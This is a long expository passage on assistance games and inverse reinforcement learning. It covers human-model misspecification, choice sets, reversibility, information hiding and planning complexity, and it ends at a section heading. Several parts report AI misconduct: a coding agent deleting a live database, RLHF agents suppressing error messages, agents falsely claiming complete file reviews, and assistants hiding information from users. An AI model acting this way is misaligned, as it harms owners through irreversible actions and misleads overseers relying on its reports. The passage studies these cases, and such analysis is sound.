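*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to get a more accurate model: adding known biases by hand, or learning from data how the person plans. Shah and colleagues tried the second on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds either planned optimally or had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were the same but also made random mistakes. A neural network was used to model the planning.

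When the network learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, planning with the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the possible reward, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would suggest. The method worked when the researchers added either of two assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to plan optimally, so its starting assumption was that people are nearly rational.

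The table shows the percentage of the possible reward that each method earned. In the last column, an exact planning algorithm that assumes no mistakes replaces the network.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns, some rewards known | Network learns, no rewards known | Exact planner assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
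| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Random mistakes only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Overvalues the near future, with random mistakes | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Among the networks, learning a person's bias worked better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that this benefit was small compared with the accuracy lost by planning with a network, since the exact planner reached 98.1% for an optimal person. That comparison is too favourable to the exact planner, which also did well with most biased people who made no random mistakes but fell to under 9% for some who did. All the people were simulated, and the method assumes that a person has the same biases in every task.

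Another option is to record what people do and train a network to predict it. The network doesn't need to know the goal if the aim is only to reproduce the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching the features of an expert's behaviour is enough for imitation but doesn't single out one reward function. An assistant, however, can't just copy the person, because it usually has to do something they don't, such as opening a door ahead of them. It needs a prediction of what the person would do for each goal, and therefore recordings labelled with what each person wanted. An experimenter can assign the goals in a laboratory, but in a real kitchen somebody would have to ask people what they wanted.

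*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that uses no probabilities. For each demonstrator, the builder sets an upper limit on how much reward their behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The method then finds every reward function consistent with these limits. The limits are normative assumptions too, since behaviour can't confirm them. An assistant that must decide whether to ask would still need a probability for each remaining reward function.

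### How much a wrong model costs

After the person takes three steps towards the kettle, the kitchen assistant is 98% sure they want tea and makes it without asking. The table shows how much that decision is worth, depending on how the person actually behaves. Asking would be worth 9.

| What is true | True chance of tea | True value of making tea | Compared with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 0.98 | 9.6 | 0.6 better |
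| Coffee drinkers take each step with probability 0.5, not 0.3 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 0.5 worse |
| The person chose a direction once, and the later steps simply followed | 0.82 | 7.3 | 1.7 worse |
| The kettle is on the way to both drinks | 0.60 | 4 | 5 worse |

When the person chooses a direction only once, both likelihoods are correct for the first step. The assistant mistakenly counts that one decision as three independent pieces of evidence. The last row is the earlier instant coffee case.

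In this example a small error in the model does little damage and a large one does more. Whether this holds in general has been the subject of two opposing analyses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the human model is slightly wrong. They measured the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They proved three pessimistic results, which cover perfect rationality and the Boltzmann model except where noted:

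- If the model has the wrong discount factor, by however little, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.
- The same is true if the model is even slightly wrong about how actions change the world.
- If the person's behaviour differs from the Boltzmann model's prediction by any amount, however small, the distance can be close to 1.

The result about discounting depends on an ambiguity that remains even when the human model is right. Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for arriving at the kettle and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. On arrival, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the later loss as 900 points, so the gain and the loss cancel and the person behaves as if neither existed. An observer therefore can't tell whether the person's reward includes them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a general theorem that no amount of data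 removes this ambiguity.

The ambiguity is harmless if the discount factor is right. But if the true factor is 0.89, the loss is worth only 890 on arrival, and each visit to the kettle brings a net gain of 10, as much as serving the right drink. If the reward and loss were ten times as large, the net gain would be 100. Nothing in the data limits their size, so a tiny error in the discount factor can create a large false goal.

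A short list of possible goals limits the effects of small modelling errors. If the only possible goals are tea and coffee, the assistant can't infer a reward for visiting the kettle. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems they found, but warn that the true reward must still be among them. Lengthening the list to make sure it includes the true reward makes it easier for small modelling errors to have large effects.

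In their analysis, a wrong β in the Boltzmann model is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. However, this result assumes the observer knows the person's whole policy, while an assistant has to act after seeing a few steps. If the kitchen assistant sets β to 3 when the true value is 1, a single step towards the kettle raises its probability that the person wants tea to 0.95. The assistant then makes tea immediately, which is worth 7.3, while asking is worth 9.

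Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also proved a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joystick, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goal the model gets badly wrong. However, this person has to depart from the model's predictions at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

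Their main result gives a guarantee under two conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best. The other, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. If both hold, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

where c is a positive constant that depends on how strongly the log-concavity condition holds, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's. A better human model then gives a tighter limit on the error in the goal.

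Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and then with recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The goal to be inferred was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all 10 players and used it to stand in for a real person. As they moved the human model from near-perfect play towards this network, the error in the inferred position fell. The bias was realistic, but the best model was accurate by construction because it was the same network that stood in for the person.

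Skalse and Abate object that the condition of a single best-fitting reward fails in most real cases, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. They also point out that two sets of reward parameters can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two papers are compatible because they cover different ranges of possible goals. An assistant that needs to infer one number, like the position of a landing pad, is closer to the conditions that Hong and colleagues studied, while one that must consider almost any goal is closer to those of Skalse and Abate.

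### People who teach and people who do not

In the best solution of the paperclip game, the person chose actions partly to teach the robot. A builder must decide whether to expect users to do this. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if they simply pursue their goal and *pedagogic* if they also try to make the goal clear.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A robot that expects a literal person raises its belief that the grass is forbidden to two thirds, while one that expects a pedagogic person becomes certain. If the person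 was literal, that certainty is unjustified. The opposite mistake, taking a pedagogic person for a literal one, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan proved that expecting teaching from a literal person is never better than the opposite mistake, in any game where both players share the payoff. If U is the shared payoff, then

U(teacher, robot expecting a teacher) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, robot expecting a teacher).

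The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.

They then tested the robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 online workers. Each worker crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Any colour could be safe or carry a penalty, so there were eight possible goals. In one condition, workers were paid only for their own score. In the other, they were told that a learner would watch the demonstration, and the learner's score was added to their bonus. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

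Part of the reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot expecting teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot expecting teaching should still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the simulation did not capture.

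A model that predicted the demonstrations better did not help that robot. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example, which can also be set in the kitchen. Over nine mornings, someone wants tea three times and coffee six times. They go straight to the kettle on two of the tea mornings and hesitate on the other. They go straight to the coffee machine on four of the coffee mornings and hesitate on the other two. Model A matches these frequencies exactly, with a one-third chance of hesitation for either drink. Model B wrongly puts the chance of hesitation at two-thirds on coffee mornings.

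Model A makes the recorded behaviour four times as probable as Model B does. But if the assistant starts each morning with even odds on the two drinks and the person hesitates, the odds stay even under Model A, while under Model B the chance of coffee rises to two-thirds, which is right for this person. The assistant infers the drink better with the less accurate human model because that model's error cancels an error in the prior. With a correct prior, Model A would also give the right answer. A builder who tests a human model only on how well it predicts actions can therefore miss a problem with how the assistant infers goals.

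### People who change once the assistant is on

A human model can be accurate when the builder records the data but become wrong as soon as the assistant starts helping. Many shared-autonomy systems assume that people steer the same way with or without assistance. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this assumption in two studies.

In one experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles. Each played for a minute in each of three conditions, in varied order. With direct control, the ball followed the keys. With assistance, its movement was the average of the person's input and the program's. With "guided autonomy", the program controlled all the movement and used the key presses only as evidence about which bubble the person wanted. The program inferred this with Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann-rational human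 model.

People popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance, but they also changed how they played. The table shows how many of the 24 described each strategy afterwards.

| Strategy described | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The recorded key presses matched these accounts. How much people changed direction differed significantly between all three conditions and was lowest under guided autonomy. This is awkward for an assistance game, because the key presses carried the least information in the condition where the program used them purely as information. The score didn't suffer, because every bubble was worth the same and a wrong guess about which one the person wanted made little difference. A wrong guess would matter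 more if the person wanted a particular drink or medicine.

In the other study, 30 people at a university used a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two cups of sweets. The program's "assistance" pulled the arm towards three false goals around the cups. Each person made two sets of four attempts. In the first set, where the person and the program had equal influence, people picked up a cup in 42 of 120 attempts. Every participant succeeded at least once over the two sets. People also improved with practice, averaging 0.3 more successes in the last two attempts of each set, taken together, than in the first two.

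Aronson and Short infer that people learned to compensate for the misleading assistance. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to use the joystick, since nobody had a practice period. Many participants had also watched others first, and both tasks were simple enough to learn in minutes. But some people said they moved the arm around at first just to see how it responded, and a program that treats every movement as a step towards a goal would misinterpret those movements.

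Refitting the human model after people adapt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new model changes what the assistant does, and people may then adapt again. Fern and colleagues avoid this loop by assuming that the person is oblivious to the assistant, but that assumption becomes less plausible the longer someone uses the product.

### Biases that help, and better sources of human models

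Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about their goal than a perfectly rational one, if the robot models the bias correctly. In one simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the robot tried to infer which of four reward settings its driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged normally otherwise, so the robot gained 0.70 units.

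The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' robot assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, though, a model that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength was still much better than the Boltzmann assumption.

These findings look less encouraging than those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner did well with several biased people despite assuming that they were optimal. This is partly because the two studies measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured the reward earned, most of which a robot could get by finding the best square on the grid. Chan and colleagues scored the probability that the robot assigned to the true goal, which penalises confident mistakes. That score matters more for an assistance game,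 in which the assistant's confidence determines whether it asks questions. Both studies used only simulated people, partly because researchers have no independent way to check a real person's reward function.

Larger collections of recorded behaviour could make human models more realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for their Minecraft assistant, some of them trained on recordings of people. Language models could also help, since they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers already use them as simulated users in training. But better prediction alone can't overcome the unidentifiability argument, because the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already predicts the person perfectly.

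Language models might also help, because people write about what they wanted, what they did and where they went wrong. A model trained on this writing may pick up some of the shared assumptions people use to tell a goal from a mistake, though it may not apply them reliably. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises standard training methods for treating the user as all-knowing rather than as someone who may hold false beliefs. Language models trained to win immediate approval then tend to repeat the user's initial assumptions, including the mistaken ones.

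## Fixing the actions and what each side can see

Before writing a human model, a builder must decide which actions the person could have taken. The builder must also list the assistant's actions and write a rule for what each side observes. In the kitchen example this took a few lines, because there were few actions and both players saw everything. The task gets harder when a closed cupboard hides its contents, and harder still when the assistant's actions are emails or computer commands.

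### What the person could have chosen

In the Boltzmann model, the list of options is part of the formula. If C is the *choice set*, meaning everything the person could have chosen, then

P(c given θ and C) = exp(β × r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′, θ))

where r(c, θ) is the reward that option c brings under goal θ, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts many kinds of feedback into this form. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, and a reward or punishment is a choice between +1 and −1. A choice is therefore evidence about the goal only in comparison with the alternatives.

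Suppose the coffee has run out, but the assistant doesn't know this. It sees the person take tea from the cupboard two mornings in a row. When the cupboard holds both drinks, a tea drinker takes tea with probability 0.9 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.1, so the assistant's belief that the person is a tea drinker rises from 0.6 to 0.93 after the first morning and 0.99 after the second. But with only tea left, both kinds of drinker take it with probability 1, so the belief should have stayed at 0.6. Once somebody buys more coffee, the assistant makes tea without asking. It calculates that this is worth 9.9, but the true value is 4, and asking would be worth 9.

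The assistant would not detect its error on those two mornings, because tea was on its list. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, note that such errors are easy to detect when the person does something the robot thought impossible. The robot can then fall back on a safe default. A person can also overlook an option that is available. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

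Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the two lists overlap and by whether the person's best option was actually available to them. The table gives a kitchen example of each class and the average regret in their simulations. *Regret* is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot with the correct list, so a negative number means the wrong list helped.

| Class | Person wants | Really available | On the assistant's list | Mean regret |
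|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | tea | tea, coffee, cocoa | tea, coffee | 0.04 |
| A2 | tea | tea, coffee | tea, coffee, cocoa | −0.04 |
| A3 | tea | tea, coffee | tea, cocoa | −0.001 |
| B2 | coffee | tea, water | tea, water, coffee | 0.228 |
| B3 | coffee | tea, water | tea, coffee | 2.059 |

The simulated person crossed grids with patches of lava, always taking the best route on their own list. The experiment covered 24 pairs of lists for each class. The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The average regret for B3 was high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2. The effects of A1 and A2 cancel out because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other and reverses its effect.

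B3 does the most harm because the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. A coffee drinker who can have only tea or water takes tea. If the robot's list contains tea and coffee instead, it infers that the person prefers tea to coffee. In one simulated case, the person had to choose between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. That route was the longest on the robot's list and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava. In B2, the robot's list also includes whatever the person rejected, which usually limits the error.

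Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, but one of their results shows that this is not always safe. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list had one more route, which avoided the lava. That extra route produced a regret of 0.666. The study involved no real people, and the researchers drew most of the lists at random, so it does not estimate how often each error would occur in a product.

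### Actions that nobody can list

An assistant that writes has far more possible actions than a builder could list. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) defines a language-model agent's actions as a subset of all the text the model can produce. A 50-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions, most of them nonsense, while the Minecraft environment of Laidlaw and colleagues has only 20,000 actions. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are efficient in that their running time is polynomial in the number of actions on each side, but they would still be impractical with this many actions.

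The person's choice set is just as open. Someone who asks for a summary without mentioning length may not care about it, or may not have thought of it, like the shopper who overlooked the peanuts.

An assistance game also assumes that both players know the probability of every result of every action. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) considers a more realistic case, where a language model gets a description of its actions and its reward but has little or no information about what those actions will do. It has to find out by acting, which is risky if some effects can't be undone.

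In April 2026, for example, a coding agent was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent tried to fix a problem with its login credentials by deleting some stored data, which turned out to be the company's live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the hosting company Railway's account. A customer who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted it at once. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface. A better guess about the owner's goal would not have helped much, because the agent was wrong about what its action would do, and hardly any plausible goal involves deleting the live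 database.

Whether an action can be undone also affects whether the assistant should ask first. In the original kitchen, when the assistant believes there is a 0.6 probability that the person wants tea, asking is worth 9 and making tea is worth 4. Suppose the person can swap a wrong drink for the right one, at a total penalty of 2. Making tea immediately is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the assistant should make it without asking.

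*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. It argues that only better tools, such as ones with an undo command, can make a step easier to undo, and that a better model or planner can't. This is true once the agent has acted, but beforehand a good planner can still put off a permanent step or ask about it.

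Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are a model's requests to run an outside program, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job with 100 calls would include nearly one irreversible call on average. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and people find reversibility hard to judge too. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, labelled 536 tools on a five-level scale and put 21.5% of them at the least reversible level. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change, since deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. Restoring a file from a saved copy can also erase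 a colleague's later edits.

### How builders shorten the list

One solution is to plan over a few high-level moves, such as ask, act and stop, and leave the details to another program. The household robot in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) has 11 tools for moving around, looking, handling objects, talking to the user and ending the task. REVOIR, a method for language models, makes a similar split between asking and acting. The planner can then compare "ask" with "act" as the kitchen assistant did. But "act" could mean sending any of a thousand emails, and the calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how well the other program will write the one it sends.

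A more cautious design lets the assistant only make proposals, which the person accepts or rejects. This makes the person's choice set very short, but a rejection can still be ambiguous. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who may turn down a good proposal because it is too much work to check:

P(accept) = σ(κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things, and d is how far it departs from the current version. The function g converts that distance into checking effort, ρ sets how much the effort deters the user, and κ sets how decisively the user responds. In one of the paper's examples, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, g(d) is d² and the improvement equals d. The user accepts a change of size 1 with probability 0.62, but accepts a change of size 3, which is three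 times as valuable, with probability only 0.18. An assistant that ignores the effort of checking will interpret a rejection of the larger change as dislike.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the user will probably reject. Their planner accounts for this and beat simpler planners in simulated tasks where checking was the main difficulty, but they have not tested it on people.

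Other builders keep the long list of actions but screen them before they run. *POLAR* (2026) blocks tool calls that can't be acceptably reversed, using a table of reversible actions that people write by hand and must extend for every new set of tools. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, treats shell commands as impossible to undo or limit, so it sends them all to review by default. Both systems assess the action without estimating how likely the person is to want it.

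Robot arms have a different problem, because the person has too few controls. A joystick moves along two axes, while an arm may have seven joints. *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019) trains a neural network to compress example movements into a few numbers and then reconstruct the movements from those numbers. When a person uses the arm, the joystick supplies the numbers and the network turns them into a movement of the whole arm.

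Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, add a belief that assigns a probability to each goal on a known list. While the robot is unsure which piece of food the person wants, the joystick steers the arm towards one piece or another. Once the robot is confident, the same joystick movements control the angle of the fork. The robot also pulls the arm towards each piece in proportion to its probability. Training rewards controls that can still reach every goal, so that people don't get stuck at the wrong piece.

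Learned controls determine what the person can choose. Jeon and colleagues point out that if someone puts down a new plate of food, the network may not map any joystick movement to reaching it. They propose treating the new plate like a familiar one. Without a fix like this, a robot that treated the user's movements as a free choice would conclude that they didn't want the new food, the same mistake as in the empty coffee tin example.

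### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

Emmons and colleagues studied *partially observable assistance games*, in which the builder must also specify what each player can see and with what probability. They proved that in some of these games, an assistant that fully shares the person's goal must hide information from that person.

They say that an action *interferes* with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but would have given the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone could recreate the second by scrambling or discarding parts of the first, but not the other way round. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones.

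The first reason to interfere is that the assistant knows something it cannot tell the person. In the paper's example, a person lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running computations on graphics cards. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software, but it can only hide entries from the list. If only one of four versions works, a person who sees the full list has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, the person is right every time.

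This is consistent with the standard result that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker who uses it well, because the assistant's choice of what to hide is itself informative. Someone who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions learns from the short list which version works. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one judges the assistant's whole policy in this way, rather than each action separately, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference.

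Hiding individual entries also becomes unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell the person everything without any drawback. The researchers doubt that the second condition is often met in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

A second reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job and cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, but only a little about the processor's brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so if the display is accurate, the person's choice reveals only their brand preference. If the assistant makes one look like it has graphics processors, the choice reveals which type the person prefers, and the assistant can use that information when it schedules later jobs alone.

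The person could avoid this by using the choice between brands as a code for the stronger preference, but the two sides would need to have agreed on the code beforehand. The incentive also disappears if both can send each other messages freely. Messages from the assistant to the person are not enough, because the person has the information to share. Asking the person works for one decision, but Emmons and colleagues are concerned with assistants that make many.

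The third reason is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and reads the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average reward of 3.86. With the summary, they treat the gap as 4 and choose correctly 98% of the time, for an average reward of 3.93. The assistant should therefore show the summary.

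Better communication would not remove this incentive, since neither side has any private information. The incentive would disappear if the person always made the best choice. The result also depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula. The calculation leaves out the effort of reading a long page, so the person does worse with the manual only because the formula assumes people choose carelessly when little is at stake. A real person who has just read which setting is better would probably choose it even then.

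These three cases are constructed examples with proofs. The paper's only experiment is a simulation with 30,000 trials per setting, in which a program played the person. The simulated person chose among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The person saw one number for every product, while the assistant saw the other number for some of them and could hide products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for the person. When the person was more rational, hiding a few products helped, but hiding too many wasted what the person knew. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing. Emmons and colleagues list tests with human subjects as future work. A partially observable version of the off-switch game applies similar reasoning to shutdown.

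Hiding things for the person's benefit is different from hiding them to get a better rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) constructs cases in which RLHF teaches an agent to suppress error messages, because the human evaluator sees only a log and rates a clean one more highly. In a similar setting, Emmons and colleagues' optimal assistant turns logging on so that the person can see whether an installation worked. The installation succeeds half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if it succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment and earns 0. With a log, they run it only when the installation succeeded and earn 0.5 on average.

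Tests of working agents have found that they often leave out information, with little sign that the omissions help the user. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. Of the reports from those runs, 80.4% claimed that the review was complete or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

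## Computing what the assistant should do

Once a builder has listed the goals, modelled the person and fixed the actions, a solver still has to compute a policy from these. In the kitchen example this took a few lines of arithmetic, because the assistant had only one real decision to make. In a longer task the solver has to compare whole plans, each specifying a response to everything the person might do next. The number of plans grows so quickly that many researchers dismissed assistance games as intractable, meaning that no computer could solve one of realistic size in a reasonable time.

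### Why a hidden goal makes planning hard

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem. The table shows three planning problems with a fixed number of steps.

| Problem | Who decides, and what they see | Complexity class | Worst-case time for exact algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | one agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | polynomial |
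| POMDP | one agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| Decentralised POMDP | two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete | most likely doubly exponential |

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves the last result, in work first presented in 2000. The other two results date from 1987. For a problem of size 10, a polynomial such as n³ gives 1,000 steps, the exponential 2ⁿ gives 1,024, and the doubly exponential 2^(2ⁿ) gives a number with 309 digits.

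The proof uses a game in which two agents each see the position of one square on a large grid. Each must choose a tile for its square without knowing which square the other has, and they avoid a penalty only if both tiles could belong to one consistent pattern. Since they can't talk, they must settle on a tile for every square in advance, and finding a consistent pattern for a whole grid is known to be hard. Twenty coin flips are enough to pick one square out of a million, so even a short game can involve an enormous grid.

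An assistance game is easier than this because the person's only secret is θ, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could hand the whole game to one imaginary coordinator. They warned, however, that the reduced problem "still has a much larger action space". Each of the coordinator's moves combines an action for the assistant with a rule for the person that covers every goal, so the number of possible moves is

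|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

With 10 goals and 5 human actions, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rules. If the assistant also has 5 actions, the coordinator must choose among about 49 million moves at every step.

Fixing the person's policy in advance removes the exponent, but Fern and colleagues proved that the remaining assistance POMDP is still PSPACE-complete. Fixing the policy also leaves out users who adapt to the assistant. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) points out that when users adapt, what the assistant has to learn keeps changing, and it is hard to tell whose actions earned the reward. A more realistic user model also makes the hidden state larger. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) has to track the user's mental state as well as the parameters that describe the user, and the paper notes that standard planning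 and learning methods often struggle with so many possible beliefs.

### Removing the exponent

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the coordinator doesn't have to search through all those rules. Because the person knows the goal and sees the whole world, the coordinator can work out the person's best action for each goal separately once it has fixed how the robot will respond to each human action. With 10 goals and 5 actions, this takes 50 comparisons instead of a search through 9.8 million rules.

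The method works backwards from the end of the task, as standard POMDP planning does. A plan σ consists of a robot action aᴿ and a follow-up plan for each thing the person might do. If s includes both the world state and the goal, the value of the plan is

V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ × max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × V(σ after aᴴ, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The new part is the maximum over human actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that the method still finds an optimal solution. The maximum can also give way to an average weighted by Boltzmann probabilities. The person in the model then makes mistakes but still takes the robot's future responses into account.

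The method was tested on a cooking game in which a person and a robot add ingredients, one at a time, to make a meal that only the person knows. The table gives the time to find an exact solution with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
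| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both methods because a plan needs a branch for every human action. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing. That gives 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans. With three ingredients, the numbers are 4, 1,024 and 4.4 trillion. A planner can discard most of these as it goes, but there are soon too many for exact methods. For larger games, Malik and colleagues used the same idea in a search that samples possible futures, which handled up to seven ingredients. One of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states, though the number of goals stayed small.

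In some solutions, the person teaches the robot through their actions. In one game the choice is between a sandwich and tomato soup, and the robot starts by adding meat. A person who wants soup adds tomato. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because bread goes into both meals and adding it would confuse the robot. With three ingredients, a person and robot following these solutions always made the right meal, while a robot that expected the person to ignore it failed up to half the time. But this success depended on the person teaching. In simulations with four recipes, teams made the right meal over 90% of the time when the simulated person taught, about 70% when the person didn't, and about 40% when the person didn't teach and also made mistakes. A small pilot study with real people was encouraging, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

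Other researchers kept an explicit belief about the person's goal but simplified the choice of action. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, compared two shortcuts in puzzles with doors, keys and gems. One, also common in robotics, takes the action that is best on average across the possible goals, as if all doubt would vanish afterwards. The other draws a single goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursues it. Averaging was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another goal out of reach, because it kept both reachable. In one puzzle where the program inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed, while the random draw sometimes helped by luck. Both shortcuts need a list of goals short enough to score one by one.

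### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

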